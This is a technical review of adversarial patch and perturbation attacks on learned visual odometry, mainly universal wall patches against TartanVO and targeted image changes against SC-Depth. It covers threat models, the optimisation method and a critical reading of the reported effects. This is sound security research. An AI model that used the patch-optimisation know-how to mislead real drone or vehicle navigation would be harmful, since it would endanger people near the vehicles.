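A threat model lists what an attacker wants, knows and can do. For knowledge of the network, NIST uses three terms. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, while a black-box attacker knows little or nothing, but may be able to submit inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box covers what lies between, for instance knowing the network's design but not its trained weights. (Guesmi and colleagues use "grey-box" for transfer attacks, so the term needs checking from paper to paper.)

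The table compares the universal patch of 2022 with the digital attack on driving software.

| | Universal patch, Nemcovsky and colleagues | Altered camera feed, Bouzidi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | any large error in the estimated position | an unsafe driving plan |
| Knowledge of the model | full (white-box) | full (white-box) |
| Knowledge of place and route | views of the surface along sample paths with known camera motion; not the exact path | the current camera image |
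| Access to the scene | one flat surface in the camera's view | none |
| Limits on size and appearance | one fixed pattern in printable colours; 30 metres square in the main simulation, 1.92 by 1.24 metres indoors | any pixel of one camera's image, but each by at most about 3% of the brightness range |
| What the attacker need not have | the live camera feed, or any access to the vehicle | a surface in the scene |

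The patch attacker never touches the vehicle but has to control a surface. In the main simulation, this was the side of a building, with a pattern the size of a very large advertising board. People can see the pattern, as long as they don't remove it. Brown and colleagues note that passers-by may take a patch for art. They also disguised one as a tie-dye design, and it kept much of its effect on the classifiers.

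### Hard cases

A patch optimised for one wall is universal over camera positions if it also works from new starting points in front of that wall. The 2022 experiments showed this kind of universality. An attacker could use such a patch against vehicles that pass the wall in roughly the expected way, but might have to optimise a new one for another wall.

A patch that worked on any street, but only against one network, would be universal over places. Brown and colleagues showed something similar for classifiers when they optimised a patch on a single network and tested it on random photographs. For vehicles, this would be a much stronger result than the 2022 result, especially if a whole fleet ran the same software.

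A patch that works on several networks in one street shows transfer if at least one of those networks was not used to make it. Brown and colleagues called their attack white-box when they optimised a patch on five networks and tested it on the same five, and black-box when they optimised it on four and tested it on the fifth. They also tried a printed patch on another developer's phone app, where it had some effect, but only when it filled a large part of the picture.

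An ordinary advertisement that happens to raise the error is harder to classify. NIST's glossary defines an adversarial example by its effect, as a modified input that makes a model misbehave, and does not mention intent. An attack, however, needs an attacker with a goal. By that standard the advertisement is a hazard rather than an attack, though it may leave the vehicle just as lost. Someone who tested a hundred existing posters and put up the worst one would be an attacker, even without computing any gradients. Hand-drawn stripes disrupted FlowNetC almost as much as an optimised patch did, which suggests that crude patterns can sometimes be enough.

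Brown and colleagues used an ordinary picture of a toaster as their control, and it was much less effective than the patch. Nemcovsky and colleagues used an all-black surface as their clean baseline. An all-white surface, random patterns and shuffled copies of the universal patch all gave slightly lower errors than the black surface, so the patch's colours alone do not explain its effect. But the study did not test an ordinary poster, so it is unknown how much more error the patch causes than a common billboard would.

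### Does universality make the attack realistic?

Nemcovsky and colleagues argue that universal attacks are more realistic because the attacker does not need to know the network's exact input. The case is stronger for a patch on a surface in the scene, since a printed pattern can't change between frames and nobody can predict a drone's flight to the centimetre. Any patch that works outside a laboratory therefore has to work over some range of views. A per-trajectory patch, made for one known path, mainly shows how severe an attack could be. Brown and colleagues add that an attacker can compute a universal patch in advance and share it online for others to print.

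However, universality removes only one assumption. To compute their patch, Nemcovsky and colleagues needed full access to TartanVO to obtain its gradients. They also needed images of the target wall from many positions, along with the true camera motion for each path. An attacker without a detailed 3D model of the site would have to collect similar data there. Any attacker would also have to put up a 30-metre board. NIST calls white-box assumptions "very strong", and says that the main reason to study such attacks is to test systems against the worst case. Bouzidi and colleagues chose white-box access for the same reason. This is a sensible way to look for weaknesses, but it does not measure how likely an attack is.

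Black-box attacks on other robots weaken the objection somewhat. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a patterned ball that disrupts robots running vision-language-action models. The attack searches for one universal pattern using only the model's outputs. *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation* (2026) uses transfer instead. Many robot models descend from a general vision-language model, and the attack optimises the patch on that ancestor without using any of the robot model's parameters. The attacker still has to know which ancestor the robot model descends from.

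Neither paper is about visual odometry, where the evidence on transfer is thin. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on CNN-based SLAM Algorithms* (2025) mentions earlier work that tested whether attacks on one pose-estimation network also worked on others, but those attacks altered image pairs directly instead of placing a patch in the scene. An attacker who relies only on a system's outputs also needs a system to query. NIST reports that recent methods can fool classifiers with fewer than 1,000 queries. A bystander can't feed images to a passing drone and read its motion estimates, but someone who owned the same product might be able to do this with their own.

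Real attackers may not use optimisation. NIST describes a study in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that a commercial detector for phishing websites had marked as uncertain. They found 100 adversarial examples, which the attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without optimising anything.

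## How one patch is fitted to many viewpoints and a whole trajectory

To compute their patch, Nemcovsky and colleagues needed a formula relating a pattern's colours to the error in a drone's estimated position. The formula starts with how the fixed pattern on the wall changes in appearance from one camera frame to the next. Hanfeld and colleagues identify accounting for these changes as the advance over the earlier attacks they review, which did not consider a sequence of images and different view angles.

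### How the pattern looks from each camera position

Nemcovsky and colleagues compute the image of the scene with the patch in it as

I_P = H(P)·(I₁ − I₀) + I₀

P is the pattern, with a value between 0 and 1 for each colour channel at each point. I₀ is the camera's view with the patch area completely black, and I₁ is the same view with that area completely white. H(P) is the pattern redrawn in the perspective of that view. The formula applies to each pixel and each colour channel separately.

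Suppose a sunlit pixel has a brightness of 0.05 with the black patch and 0.65 with the white one. A pattern value of 0.5 then gives 0.5 × (0.65 − 0.05) + 0.05 = 0.35. If the same spot is in shadow, with brightnesses of 0.02 and 0.22, the same pattern value gives 0.12. Outside the patch, I₀ and I₁ are equal, so the first term is zero and the pixel doesn't change.

The mapping H is a *homography*, the rule for how a flat surface appears in perspective. It takes a point (u, v) on the patch to a point (x, y) in the image:

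x = (h₁u + h₂v + h₃) / (h₇u + h₈v + 1)

y = (h₄u + h₅v + h₆) / (h₇u + h₈v + 1)

The shared denominator makes the far side of the patch look smaller than the near side. H has eight unknowns, and each corner of the patch gives two equations, so the image positions of the four corners are enough to calculate it. Ranjan and colleagues had already used homographies in 2019 to warp their patches to match the viewpoint. A homography assumes that the patch is flat, so it would not describe a sagging banner.

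Two images are enough to capture the lighting because a matte surface reflects a fixed share, its *albedo*, of the light that falls on it. I₀ and I₁ capture the effects of the sun's angle and the shadows on the wall, as well as how dark or bright the material can get. For any other pattern, the brightness of each pixel lies between its values in these two images.

Nemcovsky and colleagues found it impractical to redraw the scene in Blender, a 3D graphics program, for every trial pattern. Instead, they used Blender to draw two images of each view once, then used simple arithmetic to work out how any pattern would look from that position. Their main synthetic set has 100 flights of 60 frames, or 6,000 views, so Blender has to draw 12,000 pictures. *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attacks in Embodied Vision Navigation* does redraw the scene for each new pattern, using a renderer that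 can also calculate gradients.

The indoor flights had no 3D model to work from, so Nemcovsky and colleagues marked the patch area with four printed black-and-white markers. These gave them the perspective and showed how dark and bright a print looks in that room. They used the lightness of the original footage to correct for uneven lighting, then inserted the pattern into the recorded frames with the same formula. The network therefore received real footage with a computed pattern in it, not photographs of a printed one.

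That matters because the formula leaves several things out:

- **Blur.** A moving or badly focused camera mixes neighbouring pixels and washes out fine detail, while the formula treats each pixel on its own.
- **Glare.** The formula includes a reflection only if it appears in both I₀ and I₁. Where a reflection is strong enough to saturate the camera, both images are white, their difference is zero and the pattern disappears. A different position of the sun needs a new pair of images.
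- **Printing.** Real inks do not reproduce every colour exactly. Cameras also tend to store brightness on a curved scale, so a pattern value of 0.5 may not look halfway between black and white.
- **Things in the way.** The synthetic images used masks that allow for fixed objects in front of the wall, so a lamp post would stay in front of the pattern. A lorry that parks there later is not in the model.

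Most of these would probably make a real print weaker than the computed version, since nobody optimised the pattern to survive them.

### From single steps to a path

The matrix Tₖ for each step, which combines the estimated rotation Rₖ and translation tₖ, has four rows and four columns:

Tₖ = [ Rₖ  tₖ ; 0  1 ]

Rₖ fills a block of three by three, and tₖ is a column of three numbers beside it. The semicolon marks the start of the bottom row, which is always 0 0 0 1 and is there to make the multiplication work. The product of two such matrices is

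T₁T₂ = [ R₁R₂  t₁ + R₁t₂ ; 0  1 ]

The first rotation turns the second translation before the two are added, because the network gives each step relative to the direction in which the camera is pointing at the time. After n steps, the position is

q = t₁ + R₁t₂ + R₁R₂t₃ + … + R₁R₂…Rₙ₋₁tₙ

An error in t₁ shifts the end of the path by only the size of that error, but an error in R₁ affects every term after the first.

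Zhang and Scaramuzza (2019) show in *Rethinking Trajectory Evaluation for SLAM* that, when errors are small, the error in a later pose is roughly the sum of the errors in the individual steps, each transformed by the true motion that follows it. On a straight path, a rotation error therefore shifts the estimated end position by roughly the angle in radians times the remaining distance. A single 5° error at the start of a straight 10-metre flight puts the estimated end 0.87 metres off. The same error halfway along puts it 0.44 metres off, and in the last step it has almost no effect.

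Nemcovsky and colleagues measure the damage by the distance between the estimated end position q̂ and the true one q:

D = |q̂ − q|

They call it the RMS (root mean square) deviation, but the formula they give is the ordinary straight-line distance. They usually report it as a percentage of the distance travelled. Both paths start from the same pose, so a deviation of 60% after 10 metres means the vehicle is 6 metres from the position its software estimates.

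Researchers who compare odometry systems tend to avoid this measure. Scaramuzza and Zhang object in *Benchmarking SLAM* that the error at the end of a path depends too much on the path's shape. If a drone flies 50 metres out and 50 metres back, and every estimated step points 10° too far to the left, the estimated position is 8.7 metres off at the turning point, but the errors cancel on the way back and the final deviation is zero. This problem matters less for the 2022 experiments because their recorded flights were short and nearly straight.

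### Two illustrations of how errors grow

The following figures are worked examples, not measurements. They assume that the vehicle flies straight ahead and that the software has the true length of each step.

In the first example, the network's estimate of the camera's rotation is off by 0.1° to the same side in every frame. At 30 frames a second, this is a false turn of 3° per second. After 60 frames and 10 metres, the estimated heading is off by 6°. The heading error averages 3° over that distance, so the estimated position is about 0.5 metres to the side, or 5% of the distance travelled. After 270 frames and 45 metres, the heading is off by 27° and the sideways error is about 10 metres, or 23%. The sideways error is about 20 times as large after a flight 4.5 times as long, because it grows at first with the square of the distance.

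In the second example, the network gets every rotation right but misjudges the direction of travel by a constant angle θ. The estimated path is then a straight line of the correct length, at an angle θ to the true one. The two lines and the gap between their ends form a triangle with two equal sides, so the deviation, as a share of the distance travelled, is

D / distance = 2·sin(θ/2)

An angle of 15° between the estimated and true directions of travel gives a position error of 26% of the distance travelled, and 35° gives 60%. These percentages are close to the average deviations that Nemcovsky and colleagues measured after 10 metres on new synthetic flights, the first without a universal patch and the second with one. For a fixed angle, the percentage stays the same however far the vehicle goes.

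Measuring the deviation at one distance is not enough to tell these two kinds of error apart. After 10 metres, a constant direction error of 3° and the false turn of 0.1° per frame both give a deviation of about 0.5 metres. After 45 metres, the direction error gives only 2.4 metres, while the false turn gives more than 10. On longer flights, it therefore matters a lot whether a patch mainly corrupts the rotation or the direction of travel. The real errors are presumably a mixture of both and vary from frame to frame.

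The second formula holds only if the software receives the true length of each step. Wang and colleagues do not say in their paper whether they recovered the scale step by step or for the whole path. According to the instructions for their published software, the test program reads the true poses to adjust the scale, and the live version needs a scale value with every image. Nemcovsky and colleagues write that they supplied "the scale of the ground truth motions", which fits one true length per step.

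On that reading, no patch could push the deviation above 200%. All the estimated steps have the correct length, so the estimated end, like the true end, can't be farther from the start than the distance travelled. The two ends are farthest apart, at twice that distance, when the vehicle flies straight ahead and its software estimates that it flew straight back. This limit doesn't apply to a system that estimates its own scale, since a patch could also make it overestimate the length of the steps.

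### One pattern for many flights

With an image model and a measure of path error, the attack becomes a search for the pattern that makes the error as large as possible. For a per-trajectory patch, the search covers one known flight. For the universal patch, Nemcovsky and colleagues add up the errors of all the flights in a training set:

P* = argmax Σᵢ ℓ( estimated motions of flight i with P in view, true motions of flight i ), with 0 ≤ P ≤ 1

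Here ℓ is a measure of path error such as D, and P is the same pattern in every frame of every flight. A metre of extra error counts the same on any flight, so if the flights differed much in length, the long ones would tend to dominate the sum. The sum also includes the network's drift without any patch, so a pattern that adds to this drift scores better than an equally strong one that counteracts it.

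Attacks on other robots use similar objectives. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) describes a common version that maximises the difference between a robot's normal and disturbed states over a whole task. The paper calls this the strongest adversary, but notes that the attacker must know the entire trajectory in advance. The universal objective of 2022 requires known trajectories only for the sample flights.

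There are too many possible patterns to test them all, so Nemcovsky and colleagues used a standard method called projected gradient ascent, which starts from a random pattern. The pattern determines the images, which are used to estimate optical flow and then motions. Multiplying the motions together gives the estimated path and its error. Each of these calculations is differentiable, so a computer can work backwards through them to find the gradient, which is how the error changes with each value in the pattern. It then changes the pattern in many small steps to increase the error, as in attacks on single images. "Projected" means that after each step, it resets any value below 0 to 0 and any value above 1 to 1.

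Each spot on the wall appears in many frames of many flights, and its gradient is the sum of its effects on the error in all of them. If making a spot brighter increases the error from one position and reduces it equally from another, the effects cancel and the spot stays as it is. The resulting pattern has effects that mostly agree across the training flights.

The software tests each version of the pattern on a set of evaluation flights and keeps the one that causes the largest error. In the tests on new flights, these evaluation flights were separate from both the flights used to compute the gradients and those used for the final measurement. This makes it less likely that the chosen pattern works only on its training flights.

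Gradient ascent can get stuck at a pattern that no small change improves, even if a very different pattern would do more harm. The published errors therefore show the damage done by the patch one search found, and the worst possible patch may do more. For the same reason, a failed search would not prove that a network is safe.

The search also keeps the patch's position and the drone's path fixed. Nemcovsky and colleagues chose the position beforehand, whereas Hanfeld and colleagues optimise the positions of several patches in the camera image along with their patterns. During the search, the drone follows its recorded path no matter how wrong the estimate becomes. A drone that steered by the estimate would leave that path and see the wall from positions that the search does not take into account.

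### Which errors to count

The final deviation D is the obvious thing to maximise, but Nemcovsky and colleagues trained their patches on two broader criteria. Write D(i…j) for the deviation over steps i to j alone, calculated as if the estimate had been perfect up to that point. The first criterion adds up the deviations of all partial paths that begin at the start of the flight:

D(1…1) + D(1…2) + … + D(1…n)

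The paper describes this as a smoother version of the final deviation. It also counts large mid-flight errors that cancel by the end, as in the out-and-back example.

The second criterion uses every sub-path of the flight, wherever it begins. It averages the deviations of all sub-paths of each length, then adds up the averages. A step's weight is the number of terms that contain it, with each term multiplied by its share in the average. For a flight of three steps, the two criteria compare as follows.

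| | Partial paths from the start | All sub-paths, averaged by length |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Two steps | 1–2 | 1–2, 2–3 |
| Three steps | 1–2–3 | 1–2–3 |
| Number of paths | 3 | 6 |
| Weight of step 1 | 3 | 1.83 |
| Weight of step 2 | 2 | 2.33 |
| Weight of step 3 | 1 | 1.83 |

A synthetic flight of 60 frames has 59 steps, which gives 59 partial paths from the start but 1,770 sub-paths. Under the first criterion, the first step is part of all 59 terms and the last step is part of only one. Rotation errors make this imbalance worse because an early one displaces more of the path. The search therefore gains most from a pattern that misleads the network in the first few views of each training flight. A new flight from another starting point has different first views, so the pattern may lose its advantage.

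The second criterion treats the beginning and end of a flight alike. A pattern scores well only if it causes errors along much of the route, which should help it work on unfamiliar flights. Nemcovsky and colleagues expect this criterion to do better on new flights and worse on the training flights, because it includes partial paths that may not matter for the full training path.

People who evaluate odometry reached a similar view for other reasons. *A Benchmark for the Evaluation of RGB-D SLAM Systems* (Sturm, Engelhard and colleagues, 2012) distinguishes the absolute trajectory error, which compares whole paths after aligning them, from the relative pose error, which compares estimated and true motion between pairs of poses and is suited to measuring drift. *Overlap Displacement Error* gives the example of an odometry system that is perfect 99% of the time but makes one severe error in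 angle. Its absolute error may be very large or quite small, depending on where in the path the mistake happens. Measuring over short sub-paths avoids this dependence. AIcrowd's *TartanAir Visual SLAM*, a competition that uses the same family of synthetic data as TartanVO, scores entries on all sub-paths with lengths from 5 to 40 metres, in steps of 5 metres.

The second criterion adds no new views of the wall, because its 1,770 sub-paths all come from the same 60 images. It can keep a pattern from depending on where a flight begins and on how errors combine along one path, but it can't fit the pattern to a camera position, lighting or a wall that is missing from the training set. In the synthetic tests, the second criterion still produced the best patch for new flights, while the first was better on the flights used to make the patch.

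## What the tests on learned visual odometry measured

In July 2022, two groups published attacks on learned visual odometry three days apart. Chawla, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks on Monocular Pose Estimation*, altered the camera images directly. This gives an attacker far more control than a patch on a wall, so their results show how much an attacker with that control can distort the network's motion estimates. Nemcovsky and colleagues altered the scene instead.

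### Faint changes to pairs of images

Chawla and colleagues attacked SC-Depth, a pair of networks trained together on ordinary video. One network estimates depth from a single image, and the other estimates the camera's rotation and translation from two successive images, without first computing optical flow as TartanVO does. They tested the attack on two KITTI drives, sequence 09 (1,591 images) and sequence 10 (1,201 images).

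For each pair of images, the attack computes a change ξ that stays within a limit:

|ξ| < ε for every pixel value, on a scale of 0 to 255

An ε of 16 lets each pixel value change by up to about 6% of the full range, while an ε of 1 allows only the smallest step an ordinary image file can store.

The untargeted version raises SC-Depth's training loss, which mainly measures how well one image can be redrawn from the other using the estimated depth and motion, so the attacker doesn't need to know the true camera motion. At ε = 16, the average translation error between images rose to 2.5 times its normal size on sequence 09 and 3.19 times on sequence 10. The rotation error rose to 3.11 and 3.29 times its normal size, respectively.

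In the targeted version, Chawla and colleagues took the network's normal output for a pair, turned it into a false one, and searched for the change that would produce it. To reverse a turn, for example, they replaced the estimated yaw ψ (the turn to the left or right) with −ψ. If R is the rotation that separates the network's output from the target, the remaining error is the angle

angle = arccos( (trace(R) − 1) / 2 )

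where the trace is the sum of the three diagonal entries. When the output matches the target, the trace is 3 and the angle is zero.

They tried three false motions. The table gives the error at ε = 4 as a multiple of the normal error.

| False motion | Translation error, 09 | Rotation error, 09 | Translation error, 10 | Rotation error, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turning the opposite way | 4.83× | 18.46× | 5.75× | 17.83× |
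| Moving backwards | 2.16× | 3.65× | 2.30× | 3.16× |
| The whole motion reversed | 1.51× | 8.35× | 3.07× | 7.75× |

Even at ε = 1, the reversed turns put loops into the estimated path, and at higher strengths the path no longer resembled the drive. It was harder to make the network estimate backward motion. The rotation ratios compare the error under attack with the network's normal error, so a network with very small normal rotation errors can reach 18 times that error without a large false turn in any one step. Over hundreds of steps, though, small false turns add up and can ruin the estimated path.

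Attacks on either rotation or translation degraded the estimates of both, from which Chawla and colleagues infer that the network uses features that relate the two. They also conclude that targeted attacks are more severe than untargeted ones. The difference may come more from the attacks' objectives than from targeting itself, because the untargeted attack maximised a loss that can rise without much change in the estimated motion.

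An attacker who has one of the two networks can't use it to attack the other. Images made to fool the depth network raised the pose network's error by at most 4%, and images made to fool the pose network were equally ineffective against the depth network. Attacks transferred better between pose networks. Chawla and colleagues tested images made against SC-Depth on G2S, which has a similar design, and MT-SfMLearner, which is built on a transformer. The targeted changes increased the drift in both systems, though the paths kept their general shape, and the untargeted changes had no effect. These results were presented only as plotted paths at one attack strength, without error figures, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

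No object in a street could reproduce this attack, because the change to each image depends on the pair. The same video frame can be changed one way as the second image of a pair and another way as the first image of the next.

### Flights towards a simulated building

Nemcovsky and colleagues could use only one pattern for the whole flight. They set their 100 simulated flights in a 3D model of a city because satellite reception is poor between buildings. Each flight lasted two seconds, and the drone turned at a randomly chosen constant rate, typically a few degrees per second. The patch filled between 18.1% and 27.3% of the image. By simple geometry, it would fill about that much of this camera's image as the distance to the wall fell from 50 to 41 metres, so the drones must have been flying towards the building.

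Nemcovsky and colleagues tested three kinds of patch on these flights. They computed 100 per-trajectory patches, one for each flight. They then computed a single universal patch from all 100 flights and tested it on the same flights. For the held-out test, they computed ten universal patches. For each one, they used 80 flights to compute the pattern, ten to choose its best version, and the ten from the remaining starting position to test it. The held-out result is the average over these ten patches.

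The next table covers these tests and the tests on indoor footage and in closed loop. The deviations and ratios come from Nemcovsky and colleagues. The values in metres are calculated from those figures, using path lengths of 10, 1.56 and 45 metres.

| Test | Deviation with patch | Ratio to clean baseline | Metres with patch | Metres, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, per-trajectory | 103% | 3.99× | 10.3 | 2.6 |
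| Synthetic, universal, same flights | 80% | 3.11× | 8.0 | 2.6 |
| Synthetic, universal, held-out starts | 61% | 2.37× | 6.1 | 2.6 |
| Indoor, per-trajectory | 34% | 2.31× | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Indoor, universal, same flights | 22% | 1.50× | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Indoor, universal, held-out starts | 19% | 1.28× | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Closed loop, universal | 71% | 1.12× | 32 | 28.5 |

The paper gives the ratios as percentages of the clean baseline, so "a factor of 237%" means an increase of 137%, not 237%.

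A deviation of 103% means the distance between the estimated and true endpoints was greater than the distance the drone had flown. If each estimated path were straight, this would correspond to flying 62° off course, compared with about 15° without an adversarial pattern. The universal patch added 71% as much error as the per-trajectory patches, and 65% of that remained when the drone started from unfamiliar positions. So most of the effect did not depend on knowing the exact flight, at least for this wall.

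Nemcovsky and colleagues used two criteria for partial paths, both to compute the patterns and to choose among their versions, and the pairings gave four universal patches for each test. The headline figure is for whichever of the four worked best on the test flights, and choosing it after the test makes the result look slightly better than it should. This bias is probably small, because the same combination of criteria also worked best with smaller patches and in closed loop.

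Nemcovsky and colleagues plot the standard deviation between flights, but they give no figures for it in the text and no significance tests, so it is hard to tell how certain the averages are. Ten two-second flights that leave the same point at the same speed also produce much the same images, so for testing whether a patch works from a new position, the sample is closer to ten than to 100. An increase of 137% is large enough that this may not matter much, but the smaller effects in the table are less certain.

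The clean error is surprisingly high, at 2.6 metres after 10 metres of travel, although Nemcovsky and colleagues call the clean paths plausible. Part of the reason may be that the "clean" wall has a 30-metre black square on it, which takes up more than a fifth of the image and gives the network almost nothing to match. The network might do better with the bare building, which would make the patch look more harmful by comparison, but nobody has published that test.

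### Patch size and control patterns

Making the patch smaller weakened it considerably. Nemcovsky and colleagues repeated the held-out test with two smaller square patches, each centred in the original area, and left the margin black.

| Side of the square | Mean coverage | Range of coverage | Deviation | Ratio to clean baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 22.2% | 18.1–27.4% | 61% | 2.37× |
| 22.5 m | 10.2% | 8.3–12.6% | 48% | 1.84× |
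| 18.75 m | 7.5% | 6.1–9.3% | 31% | 1.20× |

The average error after a 10-metre flight fell from 6.1 metres to 4.8 and then to 3.1 as the patch shrank, compared with 2.6 for the clean baseline. Between the two smaller squares, coverage fell by about a quarter, but the added error fell by three quarters, from 84% to 20% of the baseline error. Three sizes are too few to tell whether a patch needs some minimum size to work at all, or whether the search happened to find a good pattern for one size and a mediocre one for the other.

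The coverage figures also don't quite match the sizes of the squares. A square with sides of 22.5 metres has 56% of the area of the largest one, so it should fill about 12.5% of the image, but the reported figure is 10.2%. The smallest should fill 8.7%, but is reported as filling 7.5%. Nemcovsky and colleagues do not explain the difference, so it's safer to treat these percentages as approximate.

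The white, random and shuffled control patterns did not raise the error. Nemcovsky and colleagues conclude that the adversarial patch raises it because of how the patch's colours are arranged, and describe visual odometry as robust to random perturbations.

These controls are weaker than they look. In the paper's notation, the pattern has as many pixels as the camera image, 640 by 448, but from 50 metres the square is only about 230 pixels wide in that image. The camera can't resolve individual shuffled pixels at that distance, so they would tend to blend into an even grey. The optimised pattern may contain larger shapes that remain visible. Shuffling destroys those shapes, so the control can't distinguish a vulnerability to this particular pattern from a vulnerability to large, high-contrast shapes in general. Hand-drawn stripes like those that disrupted FlowNetC would have been a stronger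 control.

The controls do rule out one simple explanation, which is that any change to a fifth of the image upsets TartanVO.

### Recorded flights indoors

For the real data, Nemcovsky and colleagues flew a small commercial drone, a DJI Tello, in an indoor arena. A motion capture system, which follows markers on the drone with fixed cameras, recorded its true movement. They discarded flights with gaps in the camera's pose or the patch's coordinates, which left 48. Each flight is 45 frames, or one and a half seconds, long and covers 1.56 metres on average, at about 1 metre per second. The drone flew towards a screen 7.2 metres away, starting from up to 8.5° on either side.

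Nemcovsky and colleagues inserted the adversarial pattern into the recorded frames with software rather than printing it, as their supplement describes. This is easy to miss because their paper has "physical" in its title and Hanfeld and colleagues refer to its "real-world experiments" with patches at fixed positions. The clean baseline is also partly computed, since it has a dark rectangle where the patch would go.

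The real footage was a more realistic test than simulation because it included real noise and a drone that didn't fly perfectly straight, and the patch still raised TartanVO's error. But no one has tested whether a printed pattern would do the same to this network.

The measured effect was small, with the error on held-out flights rising from about 23 to 30 centimetres. If the paths were straight, the estimated direction of travel would be off by about 11° instead of 8.5°. With 48 flights in ten groups, each patch was tested on only four or five flights, and the 7-centimetre increase could be within the normal variation between them.

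The indoor test and the simulated city test had similar geometry. The indoor drone covered about 22% of the distance to the screen, and the simulated one covered about 20% of the distance to the wall. To a single camera, the indoor test is therefore roughly a one-to-seven scale model of the city test, so the short distance probably doesn't explain the indoor result.

Nemcovsky and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the size of the indoor patch, which covered only 8.8% of the image on average. This seems reasonable, because the indoor ratio of 1.28 lies between the simulation's ratios of 1.20 at 7.5% coverage and 1.84 at 10.2%. They expect a larger patch to cause a correspondingly larger error indoors too, but they did not test one.

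Indoors, the universal patch added only 38% as much error as the per-trajectory patches did, compared with 71% in the simulation. Size does not obviously explain the difference. Real flights vary in ways that rendered ones do not, such as small jolts and changes in exposure, so the indoor flights may have had less in common for a single patch to exploit. The patch was also trained on half as many flights indoors.

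### When the estimate steers the drone

The earlier flights followed fixed paths, but in the closed-loop test the estimate steered the drone. Nemcovsky and colleagues used a simple path follower based on an algorithm called carrot chasing, in which a vehicle keeps heading for a point ahead of it, like the donkey in the saying. The cycle has four steps:

1. The software takes the estimated position and calculates a movement towards the target.
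2. The simulated drone carries out that movement exactly.
3. Blender draws the view from the new true position.
4. TartanVO compares this view with the previous one and updates the estimated position.

If the estimate is too far to the left, the software steers to the right.

Each of the ten flights began at a different position, headed for a randomly chosen target near the patch, and covered 45 metres in nine seconds. Nemcovsky and colleagues reused universal patches from the earlier tests without adjusting them. The most effective patch caused a deviation of 71% of the flight's length, 1.12 times the clean baseline. That works out to about 32 metres, compared with 28.5 for the baseline.

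Even with no adversarial pattern, the estimate was wrong by almost two thirds of the distance flown. Nemcovsky and colleagues call this baseline error "quite significant" and note that it limited the patch's relative effect, but they do not say why it was so high.

The longer distance is one likely cause of the larger clean error, which is 11 times that of the 10-metre flights over 4.5 times the distance. A constant error in the direction of travel would make the error 4.5 times as large, and a constant false turn would make it about 20 times as large. The measured increase lies between the two, so TartanVO probably made some rotation errors that it never corrected. Steering adds to the error because every wrong estimate leads to a wrong movement.

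There may also be a more mundane cause. The closed-loop flights started about 50 metres from the wall and aimed for a point near it, so a drone that stayed on course would finish only a few metres away. With this camera, a 30-metre square fills the full width of the view from about 18 metres. For roughly the last 13 metres of a clean flight, the drone would then have seen only a black surface, and no visual odometry system can estimate motion well from such images. Not all the flights stayed on course, but it is a bad baseline if the camera may spend a quarter of the flight facing a black wall.

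It also makes the ratio of 1.12 hard to interpret. Up close, the adversarial pattern misleads the network but also gives it some texture to use, which the black square does not. These two effects may partly cancel. Comparing the patches with a random pattern would have separated the effects. Nemcovsky and colleagues included random patterns in the open-loop tests, but in closed loop they compared the patches only with the black square.

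The patch added about 3.4 metres of error over 45 metres of closed-loop flight, compared with 3.5 metres over 10 metres in the held-out test. These were different flights, so the comparison is loose, but it gives little sign that the error keeps growing once the drone steers by its own mistaken estimates. The patches had been fitted to views from more than 40 metres away, and the drone was closer than that for most of a closed-loop flight.

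Ten flights are also very few for such a small difference. Suppose, for illustration, that the deviation varied between flights with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. The average of ten flights would then be uncertain by about 6 points, while the patch added fewer than 8. Comparing individual flights with the same start and target would be more sensitive, but the published averages do not allow this.

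Nemcovsky and colleagues emphasise that patches made for short paths remained effective on longer ones without adjustment. The average error did increase on the longer paths, but this test, which is the closest to real navigation, gives the weakest evidence of all the tests.

### The claim of a severe security risk

The paper concludes that such attacks are a "severe security risk" because someone could put an autonomous vehicle on a collision course by "simply inserting a pre-optimized patch into a scene". The tests support the first part of this argument better than the second. In simulation, a fixed pattern more than doubled TartanVO's position error on runs from new starting positions, while harmless patterns of the same size did not, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

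Nemcovsky and colleagues do not report any collisions or how far any drone ended up from its target. The word "simply" also understates the difficulty, since the successful patch was as tall as a ten-storey building and nobody tested a printed one.

Some of the study's choices favoured the attacker, notably giving it full access to the network and testing the patch on the same wall it was made for.

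Other test conditions worked against the attacker. Nemcovsky and colleagues fixed the patch's location in advance, and they suggest that choosing the location could make the attack stronger. They also supplied the true length of every step, so the patch could not distort the travelled distance, although Hanfeld and colleagues describe the result as such a distortion. A system that has to estimate its own scale would probably have larger errors both with and without a patch, so it isn't clear whether the ratio between them would rise or fall.

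The biggest gap is that all the patch results come from one network, TartanVO. The only evidence here that such attacks carry over to other networks is the transfer test by Chawla and colleagues, which changed the whole image. A fair reading is that the 2022 study found a real weakness in one network and gave a good reason to test others, but that calling the risk severe was premature.

### Replications and later work

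Nemcovsky and colleagues released their code, but no independent group appears to have published a replication as of October 2026. A shorter workshop paper by the same team reports the same experiments and headline figures, so it is not a second confirmation.

Later researchers attacked other targets. Hanfeld and colleagues attacked drones that follow a person. In *DAP*, Zhang and Mori attacked classical visual odometry in simulation, using a patch whose content moves in a fixed direction. In *Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on Deep LiDAR Odometry* (2025), Song, Chen and colleagues attacked networks that estimate motion from laser scans. They note that most earlier attacks on laser-based perception dealt with single frames rather than sequences.

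## Evidence from other localisation systems

If TartanVO's weakness were general, a patch should also mislead newer learned systems such as DROID-SLAM, DPVO and MASt3R-SLAM. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a patch test on any of them, and none of the studies below covers learned visual-inertial odometry. It is therefore unknown whether the attack transfers to these systems. *PatchPoison* (2026) describes inserting a small checkerboard into a set of photographs to corrupt the camera poses computed from them. It suggests learned models such as DUSt3R and MASt3R only as possible future work.

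The available evidence is indirect. It comes from attacks on related networks and on classical SLAM, and these attacks often work differently from the 2022 patch.

### Attacks on VGGT and DUSt3R

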